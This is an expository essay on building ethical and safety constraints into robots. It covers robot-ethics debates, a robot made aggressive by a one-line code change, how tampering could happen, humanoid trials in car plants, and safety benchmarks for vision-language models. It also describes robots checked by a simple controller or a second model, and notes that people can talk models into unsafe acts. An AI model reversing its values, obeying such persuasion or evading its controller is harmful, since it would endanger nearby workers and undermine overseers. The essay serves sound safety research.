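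The last assumption did not hold even in this research. Dennis and colleagues note that their version is closer to the rule as written than to the program on the e-pucks. That program added weighted scores for how near an action brought the robot to its goal and how much danger it involved, and the team chose the weights so that a serious danger would outweigh the goal.

Dennis and colleagues also acknowledge that the ranking always puts people before the robot, so the robot cannot pass slightly too close to somebody even to avoid its own destruction. The ranking ignores context too, so they consider it too simple for homes, where privacy can conflict with a need to report something. The arithmetic robot faces the same conflict when a child says she is being hurt. A proof could show that the robot always follows its ranking of privacy and reporting, but not that its designers chose the right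 ranking.

### Changing one line of code

A robot that can predict what is good for a person can use the same prediction against her. Vanderelst and Winfield (2018), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, tested this with two Nao robots in a 3 by 2.5 metre arena. The first robot stood in for a person who had to choose between two buttons without knowing which earned a reward and which a penalty. The second robot knew and was supposed to help her.

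The helper could walk to either button, point at either one, or do nothing. It inferred from the direction of her movement which button she was heading for, assumed she would go wherever it pointed, and predicted the outcome of each of its five actions. If she was heading for the wrong button, it waved its arms and pointed at the right one, and otherwise it left her alone.

Changing a single line of code that scored the outcomes made the robot competitive. It walked to the winning button itself, whatever the person was doing, and blocked her way if she had chosen correctly. Another change to the same line made the robot aggressive, so that it pointed her to the wrong button when she was heading for the right one and did nothing when she was already making a mistake. If *q* is how good an outcome is for the person, the helpful robot in effect maximizes *q* and the aggressive one maximizes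 −*q*.

The experiment was small, with three repetitions of each case, and Vanderelst and Winfield call the result "hardly surprising". Still, it shows that a trivial change may be enough to turn a helpful robot into a harmful one. The researchers were editing their own program, so the experiment did not test how easily an outsider could make that change.

They discuss three ways it could happen. A manufacturer could add subtle unethical behaviour for profit, a user or support engineer could choose bad settings, or somebody could hack the robot. They recommend against giving users any control over the ethical settings. They also consider encrypting the rules, or having the robot check them with a secure server and run without them if the check fails, but doubt either would stop a determined attacker. They conclude that the risk raises serious doubts about putting ethical decision-making into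 safety-critical robots at all. In Robohub's *Ethical robots* (2013), Winfield had thought the benefits far outweighed any ethical hazards.

Fixed limits are vulnerable to tampering too. If somebody raises the arm's contact speed or uses a bypass key, the arm may crush a worker who is in its way. But it has no way to predict where the worker is going and no instruction to aim for him. A consequence engine with its scores reversed would have both. An arm that doesn't need to predict what people will do is safer without that ability.

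How much access each person needs depends on their job. The integrator must be able to set the arm's speed and distance limits, and the controller can record who changed them and require a new test before production restarts. The operator only needs to start, stop and reset the arm. If a check on the settings fails, the arm should stop, because running without its limits would be worse than not running.

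A teacher should be able to choose which times tables the arithmetic robot practises and turn down its volume. She does not need a setting for storing sound or announcing scores, both of which the robot's specification forbids. The physician who uses the medication robot needs more control, since it can't work without her estimates of harm. A range check could catch some of her mistakes, such as an entry that makes a vitamin pill more urgent than insulin.

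### Safety engineering or moral machines?

In 2018, the philosophers van Wynsberghe and Robbins criticised researchers' reasons for building artificial moral agents, machines that make ethical decisions. As quoted by Poulsen and colleagues, they argue that if the purpose is to prevent harm, the subject is safety, not moral agency, and the machines should "be called what they are: safe robots". They also distinguish machines in morally charged situations from machines that people have given a moral role. Their example is Corti, a program that listens to emergency calls and estimates whether someone is having a heart attack. The situation is morally charged, but a human operator decides what to do.

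The door-fitting arm supports their argument. All of its protection comes from mechanical design, sensors and limits, which an engineer can explain without using the word "moral". Most of the arithmetic robot's specification is similar. For example, its ban on storing sound protects a child's privacy whether or not anyone calls the robot ethical.

Several replies in Poulsen and colleagues' paper accept that designers can make a machine safe for limited jobs without giving it moral reasoning. The philosopher Alejandro Rosas agrees. Within a limited domain, he writes, designers can turn the few moral rules that apply into instructions of the form "if the facts are *p*, do *x*", and only the programmers need to think about the principles behind them. He would even let Corti send an ambulance by itself once it could establish the facts reliably enough. He thinks robots will need ethical reasoning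 when they can learn about any subject and move freely through the world.

Rosas makes an exception for care robots that are meant to make patients feel cared for. He thinks such a robot might need moral reasoning, even in a limited domain, to find a compromise between the goals of treatment and the patient's feelings. A classroom robot meant to encourage disheartened children would be in much the same position. The designers of the arithmetic robot can avoid this need by leaving encouragement to the teacher.

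Another contributor, Fabio Fossa, argues that a robot can be safe and still do wrong. He imagines one that feeds a sick woman without hurting her, but keeps feeding her after she has decided, with a clear mind, to stop eating. Similarly, the arithmetic robot could obey every rule in its specification while setting sums for a crying child. Fossa is right that safety does not cover these cases. But a robot with moral principles would still have to recognise the child's tears and understand what they meant, and a teacher who looks in on the session can do both.

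Winfield replies with the case of a passer-by who stops a distracted child from walking into a hole in the pavement. The act keeps her safe, but it is also moral because of the intention behind it. Robots have no intentions, he says, but their designers do, and a moral machine carries out their good intentions. A railing around the hole does too, so this gives designers no reason to choose a moral machine instead. Winfield calls implicit ethical agents, such as the arm, "not only inevitable but a good thing", and remains sceptical about using explicit ones in the real world.

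Adam Poulsen proposes letting a robot make ethical decisions within fixed limits that always take priority. His example is an autonomous wheelchair that stops when its sensors detect something ahead. It may decide to let an impatient user steer, to respect his independence, but it takes back control if he is about to hit somebody. A plant could likewise let the worker choose how high the arm holds each door, within limits he cannot change. An ordinary setting would be enough for this, so the arm would not need to decide whether to respect his preference.

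Moor, by contrast, thinks designers should aim for more than implicit ethical agents. He expects robots to need more ethical ability as they become more autonomous, and believes that people will understand their own ethics better by trying to program it. He would judge a robot's competence partly by how persuasively it justifies its decisions. These are good reasons for research, and the e-puck's dithering did expose a gap that its designers might have missed on paper. But they don't support changing the arm, because a worker it hits would not benefit from its ability to justify the decision.

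Moor also says that people should not necessarily let a robot make a decision just because it can do so well. A robot might choose a person's next meal well, but the person would probably still prefer to choose it. For the same reason, a school could refuse to let a robot decide which children need extra help, even if its choices were as good as a teacher's.

Sharkey would rather keep robots out of roles that require moral competence than try to build that competence into them. In her view, a decision requires moral competence if it depends on understanding a social situation and has no single correct answer. Preventing a robot from falling into a hole does not qualify, because it requires only an understanding of the physical surroundings. By this test, the arm clearly does not need moral competence, and neither does the arithmetic robot when it marks 7 × 8.

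But Sharkey also asks how a robot could decide when to praise a child without moral understanding. That is a reason for the arithmetic robot not to praise children, although praise looks harmless. The designers could replace "Brilliant!" with "Correct", which reports a fact. The robot would be less fun to use, and if children then practised less, the school would have to weigh that against the risk of embarrassing them. Sharkey's approach works well here because the designers can remove one doubtful action and keep the rest of the robot's job.

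She also reports a stricter view, from Miller and colleagues, that a machine makes ethical decisions only if it can reconsider them and reprogram itself to do better. Robot A could do neither. This is an advantage for a machine beside an assembly line, because if the arm could rewrite its own limits after each near miss, the integrator's measurements from the week before might no longer apply.

### Who is responsible?

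Deborah Johnson, a philosopher of technology, argues that people remain responsible for what a robot does, even when it chooses between actions by itself. As Sharkey summarises her position, a computer system can be a moral *entity*, because its actions have moral consequences, but it is not a moral *agent*. Her example is a landmine, which explodes long after its designers and the soldiers who laid it have gone, but they are still responsible. People would still be responsible if the mine assessed the situation before deciding whether to explode, because they would have developed the rules for that decision. Johnson therefore evaluates the device, its designer and its user together.

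Few people who build these robots disagree with her about blame. The Andersons write that their machines lack the qualities needed for moral responsibility, and they want people to blame the designers and builders. Moor suggests that people could hold a robot *causally* responsible by tracing a fault to it and repairing it. Winfield and Vanderelst also place the responsibility with humans.

A robot's apparent reasoning makes it harder to find out who is responsible for an injury. An investigator can ask who set a fixed limit, but a consequence engine might also cause an injury through a prediction, a score or a weight, and the people responsible for each could blame the others. With the medication robot, those people also include the physician who entered the estimates and the people who judged the training cases.

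Johnson's position is compatible with all three designs, but it affects how a buyer should use them. A hospital using the medication robot could record who entered each estimate and who approved the principle. A school using the arithmetic robot can name the person who accepted the rate at which it misses reports of abuse, and that person should be able to switch the robot off.

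## What happens when the robot is no longer limited to one job?

Suppose the car plant buys a second arm of the same model as the door-fitting arm, gives it a two-fingered gripper and a camera, and sets it up next to a workbench. Its software accepts spoken instructions instead of following a stored path. A worker tells it, "Clear the bench," while a knife, a bottle of solvent and a colleague's hand are on the bench.

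### From an instruction to a movement

Robots like this often run on two learned models. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes such a pair from Google DeepMind. A *vision-language model*, which takes in images and text and produces text, plans the job and breaks it into steps such as "pick up the knife". A *vision-language-action model* then turns each step and the camera images into motor commands, which are typically lists of numbers that set where each joint should be over the next fraction of a second. The action model then takes in new images and produces the next commands.

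The planner also has to tell when a step is finished. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report that Google's planner could identify which fifth of a task a moment in a video belonged to 57.4% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) also describes how the model can control a robot by writing a short program, without training on robot movements.

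Nobody writes a rule for knives in either method. Action models learn from examples of movements, and Parada reports that one of Google's models can adapt to a new two-armed robot, typically with fewer than 200 examples. An integrator can check the door-fitting arm's path before the arm moves, but the bench-clearing arm has no path until somebody gives it an instruction, and the same instruction produces a different path if the bottle has moved.

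The engineers can't list the situations either. If the plant has 200 kinds of object and ten are on the bench, there are about 22 quadrillion possible combinations. Checking them at two minutes each would take 85 billion years. That covers only a single instruction and ignores where the objects are and whether the bottle is open.

The door-fitting arm could stop for anything nearby. The bench-clearing arm has to touch some of the things near it, so it must distinguish a knife from a hand. It also has to interpret "clear". The knife belongs in a drawer, the solvent should stay upright and away from heat, and the arm should leave the hand alone. The door-fitting arm's limits were easy to write because its task, actions and surroundings were narrow, and the bench-clearing arm's are much less so.

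### Humanoids in car plants

Car makers are testing general-purpose robots mainly as *humanoids*, robots shaped roughly like people. Centrum.cz's *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi* reports that a Figure 02 humanoid spent eleven months at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. In more than 1,250 hours it loaded 90,000 sheet-metal parts, or about one every 50 seconds. Although the robot had a general-purpose body, it did only this one operation, a job almost as narrow as fitting doors, in an area that BMW had prepared and supervised.

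In June 2026, at the same plant, BMW showed journalists a humanoid moving parts from boxes to a cart. Vanguardia's *Robots humanoides* quotes the plant's head of logistics as saying that such robots are still slower than people. Volvo was training its first humanoids in Ghent, Belgium, in November. Potter's *Volvo Says Humanoid Robots Will Work Alongside Line Workers* reports that they were learning to place parts in two fixtures and were not yet doing production work. Jalopnik's *Honda And Toyota Want A Robotic Future* (2026) relays a report of trials in Japan.

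| Company | Work | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| BMW, Spartanburg | Moving parts to a cart | Demonstrated in June |
| Volvo, Ghent | Placing parts in fixtures | Training, with production use planned from mid-2027 |
| Mercedes-Benz, Berlin | Moving materials inside the factory | Trial |
| Toyota and Honda, Japan | Tasks from installing wiring to final inspection | Trials |
| Renault, France and Spain | Various factory jobs | Ten robots planned by the end of 2026, and 350 a year later |
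| Hyundai | Not yet in regular production | Pilot in 2025, with use planned from 2028 |

BMW is also testing humanoid robots in Leipzig, but reports differ on which ones. Centrum.cz names Figure 02, while The Western Journal's *Car Company Puts Human-Like Robots on Their Production Line* names robots from Hexagon, which also makes Volvo's.

For humanoid robots, sharing space with people is still mostly a plan. Volvo's robots are learning alongside employees, and Dnistran, in *Volvo Is Bringing Humanoid Robots Into Its Factories*, expects them to work beside people on the factory floor in 2027. They weigh 60 kilograms and can roll at 2.4 metres per second, so a person walking at 1.6 metres per second could not outpace one. Centrum.cz's list of open questions includes whether the robots can work safely beside people without barriers.

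Rodney Brooks, a roboticist whose companies have sold many robots, doubts that laboratory successes reach customers quickly. In *Rodney Brooks' Three Laws of Robotics*, he estimates that a technology needs at least ten years after its first demonstrations to work 99.9% of the time, and another ten for each additional nine. At 99.9%, a robot loading 90,000 parts would fail 90 times. By his rule, reaching one failure in a million would take another 30 years. This rule of thumb is about completing tasks, and most failures to load a part hurt nobody, but when a humanoid drops a part beside a worker, it is also a safety failure.

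### Cutting the power makes it fall

The door-fitting arm can usually stand still with its brakes on. A two-legged robot has to keep adjusting its joints to stay upright, so an emergency stop that cuts its power makes it fall.

We can estimate how hard it would land by treating it as a rigid, uniform pole of length *L* and mass *m* that topples around its foot. Its centre drops by *L*/2, which releases an energy of *mgL*/2, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. The energy of the rotating pole is *mv*²/6, where *v* is the speed of its top end. Setting the two equal gives

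*v* = √(3*gL*).

For a robot 1.7 metres tall, that is about 7 metres per second, 25 times the limit of 0.28 metres per second calculated earlier for brief contact with the chest. A real robot's knees would probably fold and slow the fall, but it could still land on anyone within 1.7 metres.

Designers can have the robot kneel or sit down before it cuts its power. This requires working motors, sensors and software, but the robot may have to stop because one of those is faulty. A wheeled humanoid avoids the problem if its base is wide enough to keep it upright without power.

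Even a robot that stops without falling may be in the way. Brooks describes driverless cars that stopped at the scene of a fire, sometimes on top of the hoses, and that firefighters could not move. A humanoid that stops in a factory doorway could block an exit.

According to BSI, the British standards body, other standards do not fill the gap that ISO 10218 leaves for robots that move around. The standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes robots that have to balance, and the one for service robots does not cover factories. ISO is therefore writing a new standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power.

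In June 2026, ISO listed it as a committee draft under consultation, so no one could yet use it to certify a robot. According to ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*, more than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on it and aim to publish it around May 2028. DIN, the German standards body, lists a European version that began in January 2026. A second part will cover integration.

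The draft standard applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. It also doesn't cover the hazards of dangerous loads, such as acids, or of potentially explosive vapours. A humanoid could therefore meet the standard and be unsafe carrying the bottle of solvent.

In December 2026, China's industry ministry proposed a mandatory ethics standard for humanoids, according to Global Times' *China’s MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard*. The robots would have to identify themselves as robots and could not encourage emotional dependence. Like the arithmetic robot's ban on claiming friendship, these limits would apply whatever job a robot was doing.

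### Can a model recognise a harmful instruction?

Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark, named after Isaac Asimov, tests whether models can do this (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025, *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*). The researchers used software to add dangers, such as a chainsaw, to pictures of ordinary homes and offices, and created many of the questions from these. They based others on injury reports from American hospitals. A model had to judge whether an instruction was undesirable in each situation, and the researchers compared its answers with people's.

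Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with people 83.6% of the time over the whole benchmark. On the injury questions, it and GPT-4 Turbo both scored about 90%. These models are now old, and the bench-clearing arm has to do more than judge an instruction in words.

In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025), Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues tested newer models on a second version, with 319 written scenarios, 287 videos and 164 images. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 92.3% accuracy in choosing the most likely injury in a written scenario. The top models reached only 74% when judging how a proposed action would change the risk.

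The models did worse when they had to account for a particular robot's limits. Each of the 164 images came with a constraint, such as a maximum load of 10 kilograms per arm, and a request to point at suitable objects. A model failed if any of its points landed on an object that broke the constraint. Failure rates ranged from 38.6% for the best model to 75% for the worst. The best models made the most errors on constraints involving the gripper's shape and type. A model may correctly identify solvent as flammable but fail to predict that a round bottle will slip from the robot's gripper.

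The videos tested timing, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's estimate of the last moment to prevent an injury was off by 0.75 seconds on average. A hand reaching at 2 metres per second moves 1.5 metres in that time, which could take it from well clear of the bench to under the gripper.

Training can reduce some of these weaknesses. Jindal and colleagues trained one model on only 200 additional examples, and its failure rate on the constraint images fell below that of every other major model they tested. The failure rates are also higher than they would be in ordinary use, because every image contained at least one object that broke the constraint. However, the researchers removed cases where human judges disagreed too much, and a robot at a real bench will face some of those.

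Hansen and Xu, who work for Google, report that the company's 2026 planner follows safety constraints and detects nearby people better than its predecessor and other leading models. Parada describes a further test, ASIMOV-Agentic, which measures whether a planner refuses unsafe actions and asks a person for help when it is uncertain. *ARC* (2026) argues that such tests are necessary but not sufficient, because they check the model but do not certify the whole robot or determine what it may do at a particular site.

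Recognising a danger is less useful if the robot then responds badly. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests whether a model chooses the right mode of response, identifies the risk and proposes a workable way to handle it. It has 1,092 tasks about a single moment and 540 about a longer sequence, and a model has to pass every check that applies. A model that passed each of three checks 90% of the time, with independent errors, would pass all three only 73% of the time.

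A robot can also do harm by treating people differently. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2024) tests language models for discrimination in tasks such as assisting in a rescue and choosing how close a robot should come to someone. It cites an earlier study in which a robotics algorithm identified images of Black people as human less often than images of people of other races. A bench-clearing arm with a similar flaw could protect one colleague's hand less reliably than another's. The door-fitting arm's scanner does not have this problem, because it never has to identify anything as human.

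People can also talk these models into unsafe acts that the models would otherwise refuse.

A benchmark of 164 images is too small to show that a model is as reliable as a gate circuit. If the arm makes 60 decisions an hour about what to touch, keeping dangerous failures below one in a million hours means making fewer than one dangerous mistake in 60 million decisions. Testers would need about 180 million realistic decisions without a failure to be 95% confident of that. After a perfect score on the benchmark, they could be equally confident only that the failure rate on such images was below about 2%.

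### Rules in ordinary language

Engineers can also give the model a written list of rules, called a *constitution*, along with each instruction. A language model can take these rules directly in English. Sermanet and colleagues recall that roboticists in 2009 thought Asimov's laws were impossible to program because they were in English.

Sermanet and colleagues compared 339 constitutions. People wrote some of them, but software generated most of the best ones by describing how something could go wrong in a scene and writing a rule to prevent it. The software could then generate a case where the rule gave a bad result, and amend the rule. For instance, Asimov's First Law might stop a robot from performing life-saving surgery, because surgery injures the patient.

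The researchers also tested each constitution on a model whose sense of good and bad they had reversed, which helped them measure how much of the protection came from the rules themselves.

| Constitution | Length in characters | Agreement with people, normal model | Agreement, reversed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| 32 generated rules, amended twice | 12,545 | 85.8% | 78.9% |
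| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% |

The constitution's rules helped the normal model only a little, and some of the improvement may come from the wording of the question. The model had to judge whether an instruction broke the rules when it had a constitution, but had to answer the vaguer question of whether the instruction was undesirable when it didn't.

The improvement was much larger for the reversed model, especially with long, specific constitutions. Sermanet and colleagues give the example of a rule against leaving a fenced area, which a model can apply without deciding what is good. The arithmetic robot's rule against storing sound works for the same reason. But the best constitution is about as long as a short novel, so few plant managers would read it all before approving it. Amending the constitutions did not always help. Ten rounds lowered the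 average of the two scores for Asimov's laws from 75.1% to 67.7%.

In a live demonstration, a model with a generated constitution was given almost the same problem as the bench-clearing arm. It allowed using a knife on a banana but not on a hand, citing a rule against harming living things. In another attempt, it refused to allow cutting the banana because a different rule protected fragile items. Sermanet and colleagues conclude that interpreting constitutions requires common sense, and they warn against using theirs where a robot must guarantee safety.

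### A simple controller underneath

Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) tells users not to rely on the planner for safety-critical work, including work where a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone. The plant therefore needs something other than the planner to protect the colleague's hand.

The usual proposal is to let the learned model suggest movements and have a separate, much simpler controller, which contains no learned model, enforce the limits. Every few milliseconds, the controller compares the proposed movement with fixed limits on speed, force and position, using sensors that the model cannot switch off. If *u* is the set of joint speeds that the model proposes, the controller could send the motors λ*u*, where λ is the largest number between 0 and 1 that keeps the arm within its limits. For example, if the model proposes moving the gripper at 1 metre per second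 and the limit near a person is 0.25 metres per second, λ is 0.25. If no movement in that direction is safe, λ is 0 and the arm brakes.

Engineers can test this controller without understanding the model above it. They only have to show that the arm stays within its limits whatever the model proposes, even if someone has prompted it to propose something dangerous. But the method only works if the robot has a safe state. Setting λ to 0 is safe for an arm bolted to the floor, but a humanoid whose joints all stopped mid-stride would fall over.

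Parts of this layer are already on sale. Mantis Robotics (2026) announced that its MR-1 arm, which detects nearby objects and adjusts its speed, was certified to ISO 10218 and ISO 13849, with all its safety functions at performance level d. This is a vendor's announcement about a small arm with a 5-kilogram load, and the certificate does not cover the commands a general-purpose model might send the arm.

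| What the model proposes | What the controller does |
|---|---|
| Swing quickly towards the colleague's hand | Slows or stops the arm |
| Reach across the aisle for a bin outside the permitted zone | Blocks the movement |
| Carry the knife slowly past the hand, blade first | Allows it if the arm keeps its distance |
| Put the open solvent next to a heater | Allows it |
| Hand the solvent to a child on a factory tour | Allows it |

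The robot's last movement could be slow, gentle and entirely inside the permitted zone. The harm comes from what is in the bottle and who receives it, and the controller doesn't measure either of these.

A knife can cut at a force that would be harmless from a padded gripper, so the controller can't set a safe limit without information about what the gripper is holding. If that information comes from the learned model, the simple controller is no longer independent of the complicated model. The engineers could make the controller treat every object as a knife, but the arm would then have to stay away from people whenever it carried anything. It would be simpler to keep knives and solvent off that bench.

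Sermanet and colleagues propose using a separate learned model to catch harms that depend on meaning. They tested it on commands that a compromised driving model had produced in seven situations, including one that endangered a pedestrian. Without a constitution or special prompting, the checker judged five of the seven correctly, and the best versions judged all seven correctly. That result is encouraging, but a checker that failed a third of the time would still get all seven right about once in 17 attempts.

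Two models may also make the same mistakes. If each misses 10% of dangerous commands and their errors are independent, both will miss the same command only 1% of the time. If they learned from similar data and tend to miss the same commands, that figure could be close to 10%.

### Do broad models supply the missing common sense?

Engineers restrict a robot's job partly so that it won't need common sense. If a broad model has common sense, engineers may find it easier to build ethical constraints into a robot that can do more.

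A model that recognises most injury risks in a written scenario could notice an open bottle of solvent beside a heater even if no engineer had anticipated that hazard. Engineers could also tell it to keep blades away from people without first defining every kind of blade.

A broad model makes a constraint easier to state but makes the robot's compliance harder to guarantee. The tests suggest that these models are better at recognizing danger in general than at predicting the effects of their own actions. Common sense that works nine times out of ten is useful in an assistant whose suggestions somebody checks, but it is far too unreliable to decide when a robot arm should stop. Sermanet and colleagues add that models may differ in what they have learned, and that the small, fast ones suited to robots may lack safety knowledge. A written constitution is meant to correct for that, although the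 banana example shows that it depends on common sense too.

A model can still benefit a plant if it is only allowed to add restrictions. The engineers could give the door-fitting arm a camera and a model that stops the arm when somebody seems about to reach into the gap. The scanner and the force limit still apply if the model misses someone. A false alarm delays the line by a few seconds, though workers will want to switch the model off if this happens every few minutes. On the bench, the model could leave the solvent where it is and alert a person to move it.

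The model that stops the robot should not also decide when to restart it. Hansen and Xu report that Google's planner stops a humanoid when a person is nearby and automatically resumes work once the area is clear. The warehouse vehicle that killed a man in 2015 also resumed automatically.
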